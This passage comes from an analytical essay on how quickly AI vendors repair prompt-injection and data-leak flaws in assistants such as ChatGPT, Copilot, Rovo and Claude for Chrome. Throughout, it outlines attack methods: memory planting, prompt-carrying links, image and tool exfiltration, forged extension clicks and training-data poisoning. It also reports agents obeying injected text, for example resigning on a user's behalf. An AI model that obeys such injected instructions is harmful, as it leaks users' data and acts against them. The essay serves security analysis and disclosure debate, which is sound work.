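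Meta and Notion each fixed their flaw within a day of publication. Wardle had disclosed Meta's Muse flaw publicly from the start, and HackerOne had rejected the report about Notion. Publicity may have hurried both companies, but each also had to correct only a specific fault in ordinary software. In the other five cases, the researchers waited for the vendor before publishing. The median wait was between 90 and 135 days, and the three longest were for Microsoft.

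### ChatGPT: a leak that came back

Radware sent its ShadowLeak report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a company that handles flaw reports for vendors. According to Radware, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it only on 3 September, when it marked the report as resolved. Using that date would make the fix time 77 days and leave the table's median unchanged.

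OpenAI already limited which sites ChatGPT's chat window could load images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that ChatGPT's research agent could open by itself. The agent's requests also came from OpenAI's own servers, so a company's security software could not detect them.

OpenAI's repair stopped ChatGPT from changing web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the assistant could then open an address exactly as it appeared in an email but could not add anything to it, such as an employee's name. The successor flaw worked because the repair did not control which addresses the assistant picked. The attacker supplied a set of ready-made addresses, and ChatGPT gave away private data through its choice of which ones to open.

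The researchers also bypassed a restriction on ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory after it used a connected account in the same chat, but it could still use a connected account after using memory. An attacker could therefore use instructions in a shared file to plant a memory that made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering each later message. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

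Bugcrowd took four of the 81 days to check the report. It asked for more details within two hours, and by the time it reproduced the attack, Radware had supplied a version that worked every time. The other 77 days passed after Bugcrowd forwarded the confirmed flaw to OpenAI. Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again in late October because Radware had asked for news. Unreliable reproduction does not explain this delay, though it is a real problem with these flaws.

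OpenAI then stopped the agent from opening links found in emails unless the addresses were already well known publicly, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This rule closely resembles the Safe Url check. It is stronger than the first rule because it would block an attacker's newly created addresses, whether or not ChatGPT changed them.

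### Copilot: three attacks that begin with a link

Many AI services let a web link carry a prompt, so that opening the link fills in the chat box. These links are useful as shortcuts, but an attacker can write the prompt and send the link to someone else. The assistant then receives the attacker's words as if the user had typed them, in the user's logged-in session. Training a model to distrust outside content does not help much here, as with the redirected dictation in Muse's Mac app. The victim has to click the link, so the attack starts with ordinary phishing.

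The security company Varonis used this weakness against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack it called Reprompt. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page opened. A safeguard removed private information from Copilot's requests to outside sites, but it covered only the first request, so the information got through when the request was repeated. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, even after the user had closed the tab.

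Varonis does not say when it reported Reprompt. Red Hot Cyber gives 31 August 2025, and Windows Central (2026) also places the report in August. Both date the fix to 13 January 2026. Other security companies had already described the same weakness, prompts carried by links, in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft's business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. But five months later, Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on that product's search feature that began with the same kind of link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) says the researchers were surprised it worked there, because business software is supposed to have extra protections.

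SearchLeak relied on two more faults, both in ordinary software. Copilot made dangerous formatting harmless only after it finished writing an answer, but the browser loaded images while the answer was still appearing. The page's image policy also allowed images from Microsoft's Bing, which would fetch an outside address on request. A year earlier, EchoLeak had sent data out through a Teams service in much the same way. Microsoft says it looks for variants when it fixes a flaw, but it evidently missed this one. The Next Web reported that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a CVE on 4 June 2026.

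The third flaw, CoSnitch, was again in the consumer product. By the time of Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a prompt in an ordinary Copilot link only filled in the chat box, and the user had to send it. An undocumented setting in the link turned automatic sending back on. Varonis learned of the setting by questioning Copilot, which described it while explaining at length why such an attack was impossible. The injected prompt could then make Copilot search connected accounts, such as Gmail, and leak what it found through its tool for summarising web pages. A malicious page could also write instructions into Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary.

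Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, while Microsoft was still working on Reprompt, so CoSnitch was not simply a bypass of the finished repair. Microsoft knew about both flaws when it released the January fix, yet CoSnitch stayed open for another seven months. Varonis does not explain why. Three separate weaknesses may have taken longer to repair than one, or the memory problem may have involved a different team.

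Microsoft published an advisory on the day of the fix. The company rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10, recorded no exploitation and told customers they didn't need to do anything. That advice holds for customers who weren't attacked, but any instruction an attacker had planted in the assistant's memory would have survived a password change and, according to Varonis, stayed until the user deleted it.

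Rehberger also found ways to steal data from both versions of Copilot. He reported them in 2025, and Microsoft has since patched them under one CVE, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

### Rovo: one route closed, another open

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both, along with connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. In the summer of 2026, two security companies published different ways to make Rovo leak information that a user could read.

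RovoBlast, which Varonis found, used a link that carried a prompt, as Reprompt had, but was easier to carry out. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) calls Rovo's protections against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent" and says the attack did not need the repeated requests required against Copilot. Rovo's own research tool could visit outside sites and deliver the data. According to Bugcrowd's record, cited by The Hacker News (2026), Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July, and the researcher who reported it checked the fix. Atlassian paid $6,000.

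By then, Reprompt had been public for almost six months. Atlassian could have checked its own product for the same weakness as soon as Varonis described it in Copilot. The date of the RovoBlast report is unknown, so Atlassian may have done this, but Varonis still found the flaw.

The other attack hid instructions in a file that the user uploaded. When the user asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets, Rovo added the tickets' contents to an outside web address and opened it. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, nothing checked whether the assistant had composed the address itself. OpenAI had added a restriction of this kind to ChatGPT after ShadowLeak, before September 2025.

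PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May, and Atlassian assigned it a case number two days later. PromptArmor wrote again on 4 June and 29 July but heard nothing more. When it published its findings on 5 August, it said Rovo was still vulnerable. The 8 July repair had closed the link but apparently left this route open. The Hacker News found no sign of a fix by 8 August.

Customers could only partly protect themselves in the meantime. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search, but the attack still worked with it off because that setting did not remove the tool for opening pages. They can also block Rovo for particular apps or groups of users, but on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's chat remains available if any of them still allows it.

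### Other reports that stayed open

The median excludes the Rovo file attack because it has no known fix date. Researchers reported another open flaw, in xAI's assistant Grok, in June 2026, and it was still leaking data in August. A much larger group of open flaws appeared in August 2025, when Rehberger published one report a day about AI products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first 15 reports, which covered ten products, mostly programming assistants.

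Willison found that an "alarming number" of the vendors had not fixed the problem within the 90 or 120 days they were given, though he does not give a count. He thinks most of the unfixed flaws could not have been repaired without making the product much less useful, and the list gives this some support. Claude Code, for example, allowed a few network commands without asking the user, and some of them could carry data out. Anthropic could require approval for those commands without much harm to the product. But Google's Jules had unrestricted internet access, and closing that connection would take away something programmers use all the time.

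At least two of the 15 flaws now have fixes. Anthropic repaired the one in Claude Code before the series began, and in his title for the flaw in Amp, another programming assistant, Rehberger describes it as fixed. The flaws in Cursor and GitHub Copilot have CVEs, so they entered the normal process for tracking vulnerabilities, but a CVE does not prove that the vendor has fixed the flaw. It is unclear how many of the others remain open, because the products have changed so much since the tests in August 2025.

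The series also included ChatGPT, whose list of approved image sites contained a Microsoft cloud service where anyone can rent space and read its access logs. EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited similar gaps in lists of approved sites.

### One weakness in 28 models

Some flaws affect many vendors at once and have no single repair date. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes one that involves no manipulation of the assistant. Most AI services send an answer in small encrypted pieces as the model writes it. Someone who can watch a user's network traffic, such as an internet provider, cannot read the pieces but can get clues about the topic from their sizes and timing.

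The two researchers, both at Microsoft, tested 28 models from major providers. They trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering among thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the models, the best classifier came close to a perfect score. Google's Gemini models leaked less, and Amazon's Nova models leaked even less, possibly because their services send several pieces of text together.

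Because of this variation, the same report can require a lot of work from one provider and little from another. Providers can respond by adding random padding, grouping the pieces of text or inserting extra packets, each of which slows or enlarges the stream. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three and found that each weakened the attack but none stopped it. They worked with providers on what they call initial countermeasures. Adopting one of these reduces the leak, but whether that counts as a fix depends on how much leakage the provider is willing to accept.

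### How ordinary software compares

The Zero Day Initiative buys details of software flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, who have 120 days to release a fix. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,417 of its advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

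The table's median of 81 days is a little better than this. Without Meta and Notion, which made their repairs after publication, the median is 90 to 135 days, about the same as for ordinary software. The fix for Reprompt would have missed a 120-day deadline by two weeks, and the fix for CoSnitch took about twice that long.

Server-side fixes should be quicker, because the vendor doesn't have to prepare an update for millions of different machines. When a vendor releases a fix for installed software, each machine stays vulnerable until the update is installed. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the company computers that run the software. Two flaws with the same number of days in the table and in the advisories can therefore leave users exposed for very different lengths of time.

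Google's Chrome browser is perhaps a fairer comparison, because Google controls both the software and its updates. Chrome's median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders was 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. OpenAI came close to this when it fixed ShadowLeak, but the three Microsoft fixes with known dates took at least twice as long. However, a browser flaw usually has a definite cause in the code, while an assistant's vendor may first have to decide how much of a useful feature to restrict.

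Keeping a flaw secret until the vendor fixes it is safest if nobody else is likely to find it first. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch separately credits three people, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no stated employer. They may have found different parts of the problem, but three finders is still a lot for a flaw that was kept secret for eight months to protect users.

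### What the published dates can't show

Seven cases from four vendors are too few to estimate how long a typical fix takes, and they are not a random sample. Radware, Varonis and PromptArmor sell security products, so they have a reason to publish attacks that sound alarming. A flaw that a vendor quietly fixes in three days may never be written up. Researchers who are still waiting for a fix usually say nothing, so the slowest cases may also be missing. Nobody can tell from public information which of these effects is larger.

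Leaving out open cases makes the median too short. If the Rovo file attack were counted with the other seven, the median would be between 78 and 108 days, depending on when Atlassian fixed the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative's figures have the same problem because they also cover only fixed flaws. In other programmes that Lbath and colleagues studied, the share of reports that led to a fix ranged from 5% to 94%. It was lowest where finders sent large numbers of reports to outside developers.

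Estimates of repair time depend heavily on dates that researchers publish. Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch gives its own publication date but not the date the flaw was reported. Outsiders know that the repair took at least seven months only because Varonis published a date. SearchLeak and RovoBlast have no public report date, so their repairs could be among the fastest or the slowest.

"Fixed" also means different things in different cases. For RovoBlast, it means that the person who reported the flaw tried the attack again and it failed. For ShadowLeak, it meant that the reported attack no longer worked, although data could still leave by a slightly different route. For ChatGPT, the time from the ShadowLeak report to the repair of its successor was 181 days, compared with roughly 50 and 81 for the two flaws separately. For consumer Copilot, the time from the Reprompt report to the CoSnitch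 fix was 352 days. These longer counts treat related flaws as one problem, which vendors could reasonably dispute, since each flaw had its own technical cause. But they come closer to showing how long a stranger could have used the assistant to read a user's mail, which is what the user wants to know.

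## Is the delay built into the field?

Part of the delay is structural, meaning it would remain even at a vendor with ample staff and good will. Vendors can't remove the underlying weakness because nobody knows how to build a language model that a stranger's text can't influence. But a well-staffed and willing vendor could avoid most of the delay in closing a particular route for stolen data.

The delay in fixing a reported flaw is separate from the delay in fixing the weakness behind it, and a vendor can do well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI took about seven weeks to close the route that ShadowLeak used, and researchers found a way around the fix less than two months later. The weakness behind both attacks has been public since 2022, when the term "prompt injection" first appeared, according to David C.

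Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, makes a similar distinction for Anthropic's browser extension. Vendors fix bugs in the software, but no patch changes the authority the agent has while it works. Borah counts "two clean patch cycles in 2026 and no reduction in exposure". The claim about exposure is fair, but "clean" is too generous because at least one of the extension's repairs was incomplete.

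### A repair that needed one line

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act in a browser where the user has already logged in to mail and other services. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that any other extension in the same browser, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions. It called the flaw ClaudeBleed. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* dates the report to 27 April and Anthropic's patch to 6 May, a fast response at nine days. But LayerX says the patch was partial and left the root cause in place.

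The patch removed the worst of the problem. Other extensions could no longer send Claude any text they liked, only start one of nine fixed tasks. But three of those tasks read the user's mail, calendar or latest document, and another company, Manifold Security, found that a malicious extension could start them by faking a mouse click. Browsers record whether a click came from a person, but Anthropic's extension didn't check. By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, though a user who has turned on "Act without asking" sees no prompt.

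Manifold reported this on 21 May and suggested a one-line fix. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which it said was still open. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, yet the faulty code was unchanged in the version of 7 July, eight releases later. There was still no patch, CVE or advisory on 14 July.

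The usual technical reasons for a slow fix don't apply here. The flaw was in the extension, so fixing it didn't require retraining a model, and the attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen. Anthropic was also releasing a new version of the extension about every six days. It may have decided that the remaining risk was small, because the attacker first needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser. That judgment would be defensible for users in the default mode, but it is much harder to defend for those who had turned the prompts off, for whom Manifold rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10.

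A complete fix would have taken more work. In November, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension able to control Claude's website could also run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. The attack used Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Claude's desktop app. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman points out that other features are also designed to let the web direct an agent on the user's machine. Anthropic could presumably make the desktop app confirm such commands on the computer itself. The obstacle is commercial rather than technical, because this would annoy people who want to start a job from their phone.

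### The case for a structural delay

Engineers usually fix ordinary software by finding the faulty lines of code, but when a model obeys a stranger's email, there may be no such lines. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and the same numbers let it follow the user's instructions. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no reliable way to make that check.

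This is the best argument that the delay is built into the field, but it applies almost entirely to removing the weakness. It doesn't explain why a vendor would need months to correct a list of approved websites.

Varying results can probably account for days of delay, and perhaps for some wrongly rejected reports, but not for months. An attack that works half the time is easy to reproduce, though proving that a repair worked takes more effort. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, an engineer has to see it fail about 300 times in a row. A vendor can automate those attempts and run them in parallel. Bugcrowd needed only four of ZombieAgent's 81 days to check the report.

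Retraining is a more plausible cause of long delays. A model trained to treat outside text as untrusted may start ignoring text it should use, such as the date in a meeting invitation, so the vendor has to test the new version on ordinary work as well as attacks before releasing it. The classifiers in AutoDojo's tests showed how large such side effects can be, but there is much less evidence about how long checking for them takes. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for lost abilities after training it on GPT-Red's attacks but hasn't said how long the testing took.

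A training run as large as GPT-Red's is also too expensive to repeat for every report, so a company that relies on training will tend to address reported attacks together when it trains its next model. A report that arrives just after a release may have to wait for the following one.

David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Rewording therefore shortens the time a repair stays effective, though it doesn't delay the first repair. A vendor could block every reported message on the day it arrived and remain vulnerable the whole time, yet look excellent in a table of repair times.

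### How OpenAI updates Atlas

OpenAI has given the fullest public description of a cycle for retraining an assistant against new attacks. It applied the cycle to the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser it launched in October 2025. The agent can click and type on websites as the user would. OpenAI describes these steps:

1. The company trains a language model to attack the agent. The attacker learns by reinforcement, from its own successes and failures.
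2. The attacker writes an injection and tries it in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this to revise the injection, often several times, before it submits a final version.
3. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it. Attacks that currently succeed get priority.
4. Engineers use the records to improve monitoring, the agent's standing safety instructions and other protections outside the model.
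5. OpenAI releases the updated agent to all Atlas users.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker put an email in a test user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. Some of the attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

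OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop" but gives no turnaround times. It announced the update on 22 December 2025, after every user had received it, and didn't say when the attacker had found the new class of attacks or how long the retraining took. It is therefore unclear from the field's best-documented retraining cycle whether retraining takes days or months. OpenAI also doesn't describe any testing for side effects.

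The cycle does avoid one source of delay, because when OpenAI finds an attack itself, no outsider has to convince a triage team that the attack is real. The cycle can also start from attacks on real users. When Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the company had prioritized systems for quickly spotting and blocking attack campaigns. Willison likes this approach because OpenAI runs a central service and can watch for new attacks across all its users. But he points out that detection comes too late for the first people an attack reaches. He also doubts guardrails in general, because he considers a 99% success rate "a failing grade" in application security.

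Six months after the December update, LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their own guardrails, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). The update may still have stopped everything it was trained to stop. The result fits OpenAI's expectation that attackers will keep adapting.

OpenAI then set 9 August 2026 as the closing date for Atlas and moved its agentic browsing into the ChatGPT desktop app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The same kind of agent will continue to read strangers' web pages there, so retraining is still needed.

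### The case against

In most of the published cases of data theft, the last step exploited a fault in ordinary software. Willison lists the common ways the data gets out: images whose addresses carry data, tools that can make web requests, and lists of approved sites broad enough to include one that the attacker controls. He has seen the image attack in dozens of systems. A vendor can check its own product for this flaw before release without a new theory of language models.

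Some of these faults are much older than AI assistants. Browsers have long kept one website's code from reading another website's data, but an agent that reads several sites and acts on all of them can carry data across that barrier. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces the problem to tools that move data between zones with different levels of trust, often along paths developers did not expect. The security firm accepts that models can't distinguish data from instructions, but developers could restore much of the missing isolation without solving that problem, though this would take a redesign rather than a quick patch.

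Vendors can release server-side fixes to everyone at once, and they can also see attacks in progress. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get a message right, so a vendor that logs failed tool calls may notice the attackers while they are still practising. An attacker who practises on their own account would be harder to notice, but the attempts would still run on the vendor's computers.

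Vendors can also act very quickly when they have a reason. Meta and Notion each repaired a flaw within a day of its publication, and Meta switched off its support assistant on the day it discovered the Instagram takeovers. These were easy cases, though, and publicity doesn't always bring a quick fix. Atlassian's Rovo apparently still had its file flaw three days after PromptArmor described it publicly.

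For ordinary faults, a delay of several months seems to reflect mostly the vendor's priorities. Even an ideal vendor would need some time, because engineers have to find the fault, test the change and look for variants. Google takes about six weeks to do this for a typical flaw in Chrome. It seems reasonable to treat that much delay as built into the field and to ask vendors to explain anything longer.

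### SQL injection and Spectre

SQL injection shows how long a field can take to fix a flaw even when it has a complete remedy. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring better defaults, and the attack is now rare. Parameterised queries had existed well before the peak, so for most of that time developers had the technology but were held back by deadlines, code that already worked and tutorials that taught the unsafe method.

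David C fears a repeat as companies build language models into most of their applications. The technical position is worse this time because no equivalent of the parameterised query works for every task, though CaMeL comes close for some. It fixes the assistant's plan before the assistant reads any outside text, much as a parameterised query fixes the command before the database receives the surname. If vendors are slow to adopt such designs for tasks where they work, the delay will be the same kind as the one before 2010.

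Spectre, a group of processor flaws that became public in January 2018, is a better comparison for the tasks that remain. A processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker's program can use them to work out secrets such as passwords. Modern processors get much of their speed from running instructions early, so manufacturers couldn't just remove the feature. Instead, they and software developers added partial protections, including changes to operating systems and to the programs that translate code for the processor. Browser makers put different websites in separate processes. Some of these measures slowed computers down, and researchers kept finding new variants for years.

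Prompt injection has the same problem, because the ability to act on what it reads makes an assistant useful and also leaves it open to attack. One would expect partial protections that make the assistant somewhat less useful, followed by new variants of the attack, and this is roughly what has happened.

The comparison with Spectre fails in two ways. Prompt injection is more urgent, because anyone can attempt it by sending an email, whereas a Spectre attack takes a lot of skill and a way to run code on the victim's machine. Partial protections for assistants can also spread far more quickly, if vendors release them, because a vendor can replace a model for all its users in a day, while people keep a processor for years.

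### Should researchers report every injection privately?

If the weakness can't be removed, the purpose of reporting it privately is unclear. In April 2025, the security researcher Michael Bargury argued in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that coordinated disclosure makes no sense for a single successful prompt. Blocking that prompt does little for users, since another will turn up, often on the same day. Worse, calling the flaw "fixed" leads customers to believe they are safe.

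On this view, the vendor has chosen how much risk to accept in exchange for a more powerful assistant, and its users have to live with that choice. A public demonstration shows them the risk they have accepted. Bargury would treat injections like malware. When defenders find a new virus, they share its hash, a short fingerprint that lets other people's security software recognise the file, as soon as possible. They don't privately report each virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

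The argument against publishing flaws early is that it helps attackers. Security Unlocked, a security website, says that attackers were using one week's newly disclosed flaws in AI tools within 10 to 13 hours. This is weak evidence, since it is one site's figure for a single week. It also seems to concern software that companies install and patch themselves, where thousands of administrators must each apply a fix before attackers reach them. With a hosted assistant, only the vendor has to apply it. Still, if Notion or Meta had needed a full day to do so, 13 hours would not have been enough.

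The malware comparison is also imperfect, because a hash identifies a malicious file without giving anyone a copy of it. Injections have no equivalent, since an attacker can change one word so that the hash no longer matches, and publishing the text gives everyone the attack. Defenders also mostly share malware that criminals already use, whereas criminals may not yet know about a researcher's new injection.

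Besides blocking the one prompt, a vendor can also train its model on a privately reported attack. OpenAI trains on the attacks that its own attacker finds. Any single report will make little difference, though.

Bargury still wants researchers to report faults in an agent's architecture privately, because vendors can take risks without realising it and disclosure helps when a flaw can be fixed. EchoLeak clearly meets that condition, since Microsoft could close the gaps in its link filter and image policy, and so do most of the other data leaks. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and mostly concerns reports that show only that a certain wording worked. For those, researchers can reasonably publish the type of attack and what it achieved without waiting, and leave out the working text. When a flaw lets data out by a route the vendor can close, researchers should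 report it privately and set a deadline, because without one the vendor has little reason to hurry.

### Did the attacks of July 2026 share a cause?

In July 2026, four groups published findings about AI agents within about ten days. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) argues that they all exposed the same flaw, in which the model works correctly but something around it fails. If so, a single remedy might shorten many delays.

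One of the four was Manifold's forged click. Another group connected an agent to a test inbox and sent it carefully written emails from outside. The emails passed the spam filter, and more than half the time the agent saved the sender's instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user. The false memory could influence later conversations until somebody found it.

Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep attacked the model itself. They trained an open-weight model on just ten tainted examples, after which it wrote code with a hidden security hole, even for requests it had not been trained on. This took about an hour and cost less than £75. Larger models were easier to poison. A user who downloads a poisoned model has almost no way to discover the problem, because the model works normally the rest of the time.

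PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack, and found that 931 of them changed within six weeks. Providers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already in use. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. A connector that a company checked in June may have been quite different by July.

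| Finding | What failed | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forged click | Software that didn't check who had clicked | One line of code |
| Memory planted by email | A model that accepted a stranger's instruction, and software that let it save the instruction unasked | Asking the user first, and labelling where each memory came from |
| Poisoned model | The model's own training | Using models from a trusted source; inspection is unreliable |
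| Changing connectors | A review that had gone out of date | New approval whenever a tool is added |

This comparison contradicts the claim of a shared cause. The poisoned model misbehaved because the fault was in its weights. The model that saved the email's instructions failed as models have since 2022. The forged click would have worked even against a perfect model. In each case, an assistant or its owner trusted something without checking where it came from, but that description covers most of computer security and is too broad to identify a specific repair. The four remedies are the responsibility of different people and would take very different amounts of time.

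### Technology, incentives and missing rules

The table assigns each part of the delay to its main cause.

| Part of the delay | Main cause | Would ample staff and good will remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping models from obeying outside text | Technology | No |
| Retraining a model and testing the result | Technology | Partly |
| Reproducing an attack that works only sometimes | Technology | Mostly |
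| Closing a known exit for stolen data | Incentives | Mostly |
| Limiting what an assistant may do | Incentives; also technology for open-ended requests | For tasks whose steps the user specifies |
| Deciding whether a report counts and when it is resolved | Incentives and missing rules | Mostly |
| Telling users | Missing rules | Yes |

Vendors have clear incentives to delay fixes. The Next Web observes that the known safeguards slow an agent down, while vendors are selling speed. Adding a confirmation step annoys every user every day, but leaving a flaw open for another month usually does the vendor no visible harm. It harms the few users whom an attacker reaches, and they may never find out.

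Rules could change that calculation, but the existing ones fit assistants poorly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that agents create security problems that existing cybersecurity frameworks "were not designed to address" (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026)). Its members are not neutral, because they would have to follow any new rules, but the gaps do exist. Vendors have almost no legal duty to tell anyone about a flaw with no known victims, and bounty programmes differ on which manipulation flaws qualify.

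A legal deadline might well have got the forged-click flaw fixed in June, but it couldn't have produced a model that ignores instructions from strangers. A badly written deadline could even make things worse by rewarding vendors for blocking one wording of an attack and closing the report. A better rule would make vendors state what they had changed and what they had decided to leave. When Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved, the faulty code was still there, and nobody outside the company could tell whether a fix was coming or Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk.
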